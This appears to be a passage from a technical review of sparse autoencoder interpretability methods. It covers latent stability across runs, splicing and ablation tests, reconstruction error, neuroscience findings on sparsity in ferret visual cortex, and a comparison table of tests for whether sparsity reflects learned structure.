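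Unstable latents may be different descriptions of the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues illustrated this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 features in nearly every run. Latents for the 20 features in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time, although different runs placed them in similar subspaces.

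In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents described another run's unstable latents nearly as well as that run's own main directions did. However, the unstable latents had an effective dimension of about 60% of the activation space's. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of the squared length of a typical direction, so some overlap is expected by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues provide better evidence with a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their directions. It worked almost as well on another run as on the run used to train it, so instability seems to be concentrated in particular parts of the space.

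But separate runs do not always find the same subspaces. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied a model that predicts protein structures and grouped latents that fired on the same protein motifs. These groups spanned different subspaces in different runs, although another way of grouping the latents might have given a different result.

### Agreement and faithfulness

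*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs, given unlimited data, produce approximately the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign. This standard is useful for repeatable research, but whether an SAE meets it depends on the training method as well as the network.

Runs can agree because they share the same error. If a dataset never contains "short" without "starts with S", every run may learn the same absorbed latent. An L1 penalty can also raise agreement without improving reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose report that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed, so matches found between its layers may partly reflect the shared seed.

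Agreement is also a poor guide to how many latents should be active. In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the unstable share rose from 5.3% with 32 active latents to 11.8% with 80. Judging by agreement alone would favor 32, but too low a limit can make latents mix features.

Two faithful dictionaries can disagree. Suppose a network has 100,000 features and each run perfectly recovers a random 30,000 of them. Every latent is faithful, but only about 30% match between runs. This probably doesn't explain the disagreement Paulo and Belrose found in Llama, because larger dictionaries should then agree more, and theirs agreed less. Two runs can also find different latents that span the same plane, which is harmless if the model uses the plane as a whole. An analyst could then trust conclusions about the plane, but not labels for the individual latents.

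### Running the model on the reconstruction

An intervention can test whether a dictionary has captured what the model needs. The simplest is splicing, in which researchers replace an activation vector $x$ with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, run the rest of the model and measure how much worse it predicts text. They often report the share of loss recovered,

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{splice}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

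where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting the activation to zero. If the original loss is 3.0, the spliced loss 3.5 and the zeroed loss 13.0, the score is 95%. This sounds excellent, but only because zeroing the activation nearly destroys the model. An increase of 0.5 could undo much of what the model gained from training, so the added loss itself is more informative.

A reconstruction can improve a model's performance without being faithful. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) spliced the reconstructions of 48 crosscoders into a model trained to use software tools. All 48 improved the model's tool use, whereas a faithful reconstruction would have reproduced the model's mistakes. The size of the improvement was almost uncorrelated with reconstruction error (0.08). The paper suggests that the TopK limit removed noise and kept what the task needed.

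### Whether the leftover error matters

Splicing measures the total damage from the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, but the damage could come from missing features or simply from disturbing the model. In 2024, Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions of GPT-2's activations with random vectors at the same distance from the originals. The SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than the random vectors did, which suggested that the SAE errors were unusually harmful.

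Lee and Heimersheim (2024) argued in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that this comparison was unfair, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, whereas Gurnee's noise was equally likely to point in any direction. They instead moved activations along the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations, which removed most of the gap. In layer 6, SAE errors and this more realistic noise had nearly the same effect, though results varied between layers. SAE errors are therefore harmful, but not unusually so for their size and direction.

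In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used linear regression to predict an SAE's error from the original activation $x$. If an SAE has no latent for a direction $u$ of length 1, it may lose the component $(u \cdot x)u$, which is a linear function of $x$, unlike an error caused by a latent switching on at the wrong time. Depending on the SAE, the regression explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Simple shrinkage would also be predictable, but that error would point along $x$, and the predicted errors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with $x$.

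The predictable part seems to contain features that the SAE has not learned. A new SAE trained on this part reconstructed it somewhat better than one trained on the unpredictable part did, and its latents scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed nearly constant as dictionaries grew with L0 fixed, so larger dictionaries may never remove it. A better search for the active latents reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged.

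Engels and colleagues then added each part of the error back to the reconstruction. Each part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so the unpredictable part matters too. This doesn't show that the unpredictable part contains features, however, because realistic noise of similar size also harms predictions, and removing that noise would improve them.

### Removing single latents

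To test one latent, researchers can set it to zero in the reconstruction and measure how the predictions change. This is more specific than splicing, but the result depends on how they remove the latent. Delisle and Tan zeroed latents and also tried replacing each latent's activations with random values from the same latent. When they replaced activations at every token in GPT-2, only 4% of the 50 most important latents recurred in another run. With the same dictionaries, 83% recurred when they used only non-zero values and replaced activations only where the latent already fired. In Pythia-1.4B, this restricted method gave only 27.5%, so it does not always make the results repeatable.

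The effects of single latents may not add up either. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared the effects of changing latents separately and together. In one steering task, adding the separate effects predicted the order of the combined effects with a score of 0.59, and including interactions between pairs raised the score to 0.78. In tests on Gemma 3 1B, reconstruction error was almost unrelated to how often the predicted combined effect had the wrong sign. An SAE that reconstructs activations accurately can therefore still be a poor guide to the combined effects of its latents.

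A small effect of an intervention is also hard to interpret. Other units may have the same function, as with the six neurons that promote words after "an", or the latent may matter only on rare text.

The size of the effect can also depend on the sparsity setting. Lee and Heimersheim found that moving GPT-2's activations along a latent's direction changed the model's predictions more when the SAE had a lower L0. This may be because latents in very sparse SAEs combine several features, in which case a strong effect would be a sign of mixing rather than of a better unit.

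### A causal effect without a unit the model uses

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how an intervention can change a network's output through a part of the network that is normally inactive. Consider a network that turns an input $x$ into the vector $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, where $h_i$ is the $i$-th entry of $h$. The output is always $x$, and it comes entirely from $h_3$. The network doesn't use $h_1$ to compute the output. It does use $h_2$, but this entry is always zero.

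Suppose we now replace only the component along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ with its value for another input, $x + \delta$. This adds $(\delta/2, \delta/2, 0)$ to the vector, so the output rises by $2 \times \delta/2 = \delta$. The output changes exactly as it would if the network stored $x$ along $v$, even though the intervention copied the difference from an entry the network ignores to one it never uses in normal operation. An SAE latent with direction $v$ could pass the same test without being part of the network's normal computation.

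A partial check is to compare the effect with the effect of replacing the whole activation vector. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that directions trained to produce large effects could have larger effects than the whole vector. When that happens, at least some of the direction's effect must come from the intervention. But the example above would pass this check, because replacing the whole vector also changes the output by $\delta$. Researchers also need to trace which later parts of the network respond and check that those parts normally receive a varying signal.

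The paper also describes the reverse case, in which the moral framing of a text can be decoded from a language model's activations but has no measurable effect on the model's moral judgments. A latent for that framing could match a property that the model represents but not explain those judgments.

### Sparsity in the developing visual cortex

Repetition and intervention both examine a network after training. In *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (2009), Berkes, White and Fiser instead asked whether sparsity increases while a brain is learning to see. They reasoned that if the cortex adapts to produce the sparsest possible description of natural scenes, its activity should become sparser with visual experience. They confirmed that this happened in a sparse coding model trained on photographs.

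They then recorded from the visual cortex of 15 ferrets aged from 29 days, when the eyes open, to 151 days. Each animal watched scenes from a film for 25 minutes while 16 electrodes recorded the activity of small groups of neurons. Contrary to the prediction, sparsity decreased with age on all three measures. The correlations with age were −0.65 for lifetime sparsity, −0.75 for population sparsity and −0.79 for the share of inactive units. The recorded activity also became more interdependent.

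Berkes and colleagues ran another test on three adult rats. In a sparse coding model, several combinations of neurons can describe the same image, and connections between the neurons help select a sparse one. Weakening these connections made the model's activity less sparse. Anaesthesia is thought to weaken similar connections in the cortex while leaving most visual input intact, but it made the rats' activity sparser. The researchers concluded that sparse activity in the cortex is probably a side effect of neurons being selective, not something the cortex actively maximises.

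Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, replied that sparsity can increase or decrease during learning, depending on the starting conditions. Their model adjusts each neuron's firing threshold to maintain a target average rate. Its sparsity decreased when it started with high thresholds and strong inhibition between neurons, and increased when it started with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition. Both versions ended with similar levels of sparsity and matched the responses of monkey neurons about equally well. Sparsity could also increase or decrease in Olshausen and Field's program, depending on the size of its initial random templates.

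This is a good answer to the ferret result, because a network can learn a sparse code while becoming less sparse. It does not explain the anaesthesia result, which Zylberberg and DeWeese acknowledge may be a further problem for sparse coding. But that result depends on whether anaesthesia affects the cortex as Berkes and colleagues assumed.

### The same test across training checkpoints

An equivalent test for a language model would use checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Researchers would run every checkpoint on the same text and measure the population and lifetime sparsity of its neurons. To study features in the residual stream, they could train a new SAE on each checkpoint. A TopK SAE fixes L0, so they would have to check whether reconstruction improved at the same L0.

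A rise in neuron sparsity alone would be weak evidence of learned structure, because it also happens with random data. Researchers should therefore train a matching network on random data and repeat the main run with different initial biases. If a network that starts very sparse becomes denser and one that starts dense becomes sparser, both may be approaching a level set by the training method and the data. The random-data run would help separate the effect of the training method from that of the data. Evidence for learned structure would be stronger if particular latents appeared when the model acquired a related ability and later interventions on them affected that ability.

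### The tests side by side

The table gives each explanation's simplest prediction. "Forced" here means the analysis tool imposed the sparsity, not that designers built it into the model.

| Test | Forced by the tool | Training dynamics | Learned structure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with unstructured data at the same L0 | Similar error on both | Lower error if many neurons are silent | Lower error on real activations | The structure may come straight from the input |
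| Give the network random weights | Similar scores | More silent neurons after training | Better scores after training, on facts the network must compute | Easy tests reward latents for single words |
| Train the network on random data | Codes remain sparse | Neurons remain mostly silent | Meaningful latents disappear | The network may memorise the data |
| Freeze part of the SAE at random | Frozen SAE does as well | No clear prediction | Full SAE does better | "Nearly frozen" parts can still learn |
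| Check against known features | Latents miss them | Silent neurons need not track them | Latents track them | Someone must know the features in advance |
| Vary L0 or the penalty | Latents or labels change | The model's own neurons do not change | Main latents persist over a suitable range | Different penalties can share a bias |
| Remove a subspace and retrain | Similar latents return | Latents do not return | Latents do not return | It tests the subspace, not single latents |
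| Repeat with new seeds | Latents differ, unless the penalty favours one answer | Runs may agree on the active neurons | Latents or their subspaces recur | Runs can share a mistake or find different true features |
| Splice in the reconstruction | Loss rises as the limit tightens | Omitting silent neurons costs little | Small added loss | A good copy can use the wrong parts |
| Remove or change a latent | Little effect, or damage from broken cancellation | No effect if a neuron is truly inactive | A specific, predictable effect | Unused pathways can create effects, and duplicates can hide them |
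| Follow training checkpoints | Sparse codes throughout, with no gain in accuracy | Neurons fall silent early, even on random data | Latents appear with related abilities | The trend depends on the starting point |

In an invented example, a BatchTopK SAE trained on a language model's residual stream has 32,768 latents and an L0 of 60. Its latents score 0.86 on interpretability, but those of an SAE trained on a copy of the model with random weights score 0.84. Replacing the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction raises the model's loss from 3.0 to 3.2, and 45% of the latents recur in a second training run. Raising L0 to 200 changes many of the latents' directions and makes them overlap less.

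The interpretability score is weak evidence that the latents reflect learning, because the random network scores almost as high. The modest rise in loss rules out a very poor reconstruction but is not evidence for any particular latent. The change at higher L0 suggests that many latents are mixtures, so the analyst should prefer the SAE with an L0 of 200 and repeat the other tests on it.

Suppose one latent in the new SAE responds to legal citations. It recurs in five runs and in a JumpReLU SAE, and changing it affects the model's predictions of case names but little else. The analyst traces this effect to later neurons that normally respond to citations. This latent is a good candidate for something the model uses. A second latent seems to respond to formal writing, and setting it to zero has the largest effect, but it appears in only one run, and most of its effect comes from a component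 that another latent normally cancels. The analyst should not treat it as a unit of the model.

Even the citation latent could be incomplete, because absorption may have left the same gap in every run. To check, the analyst would need a list of citations that did not come from the SAE.
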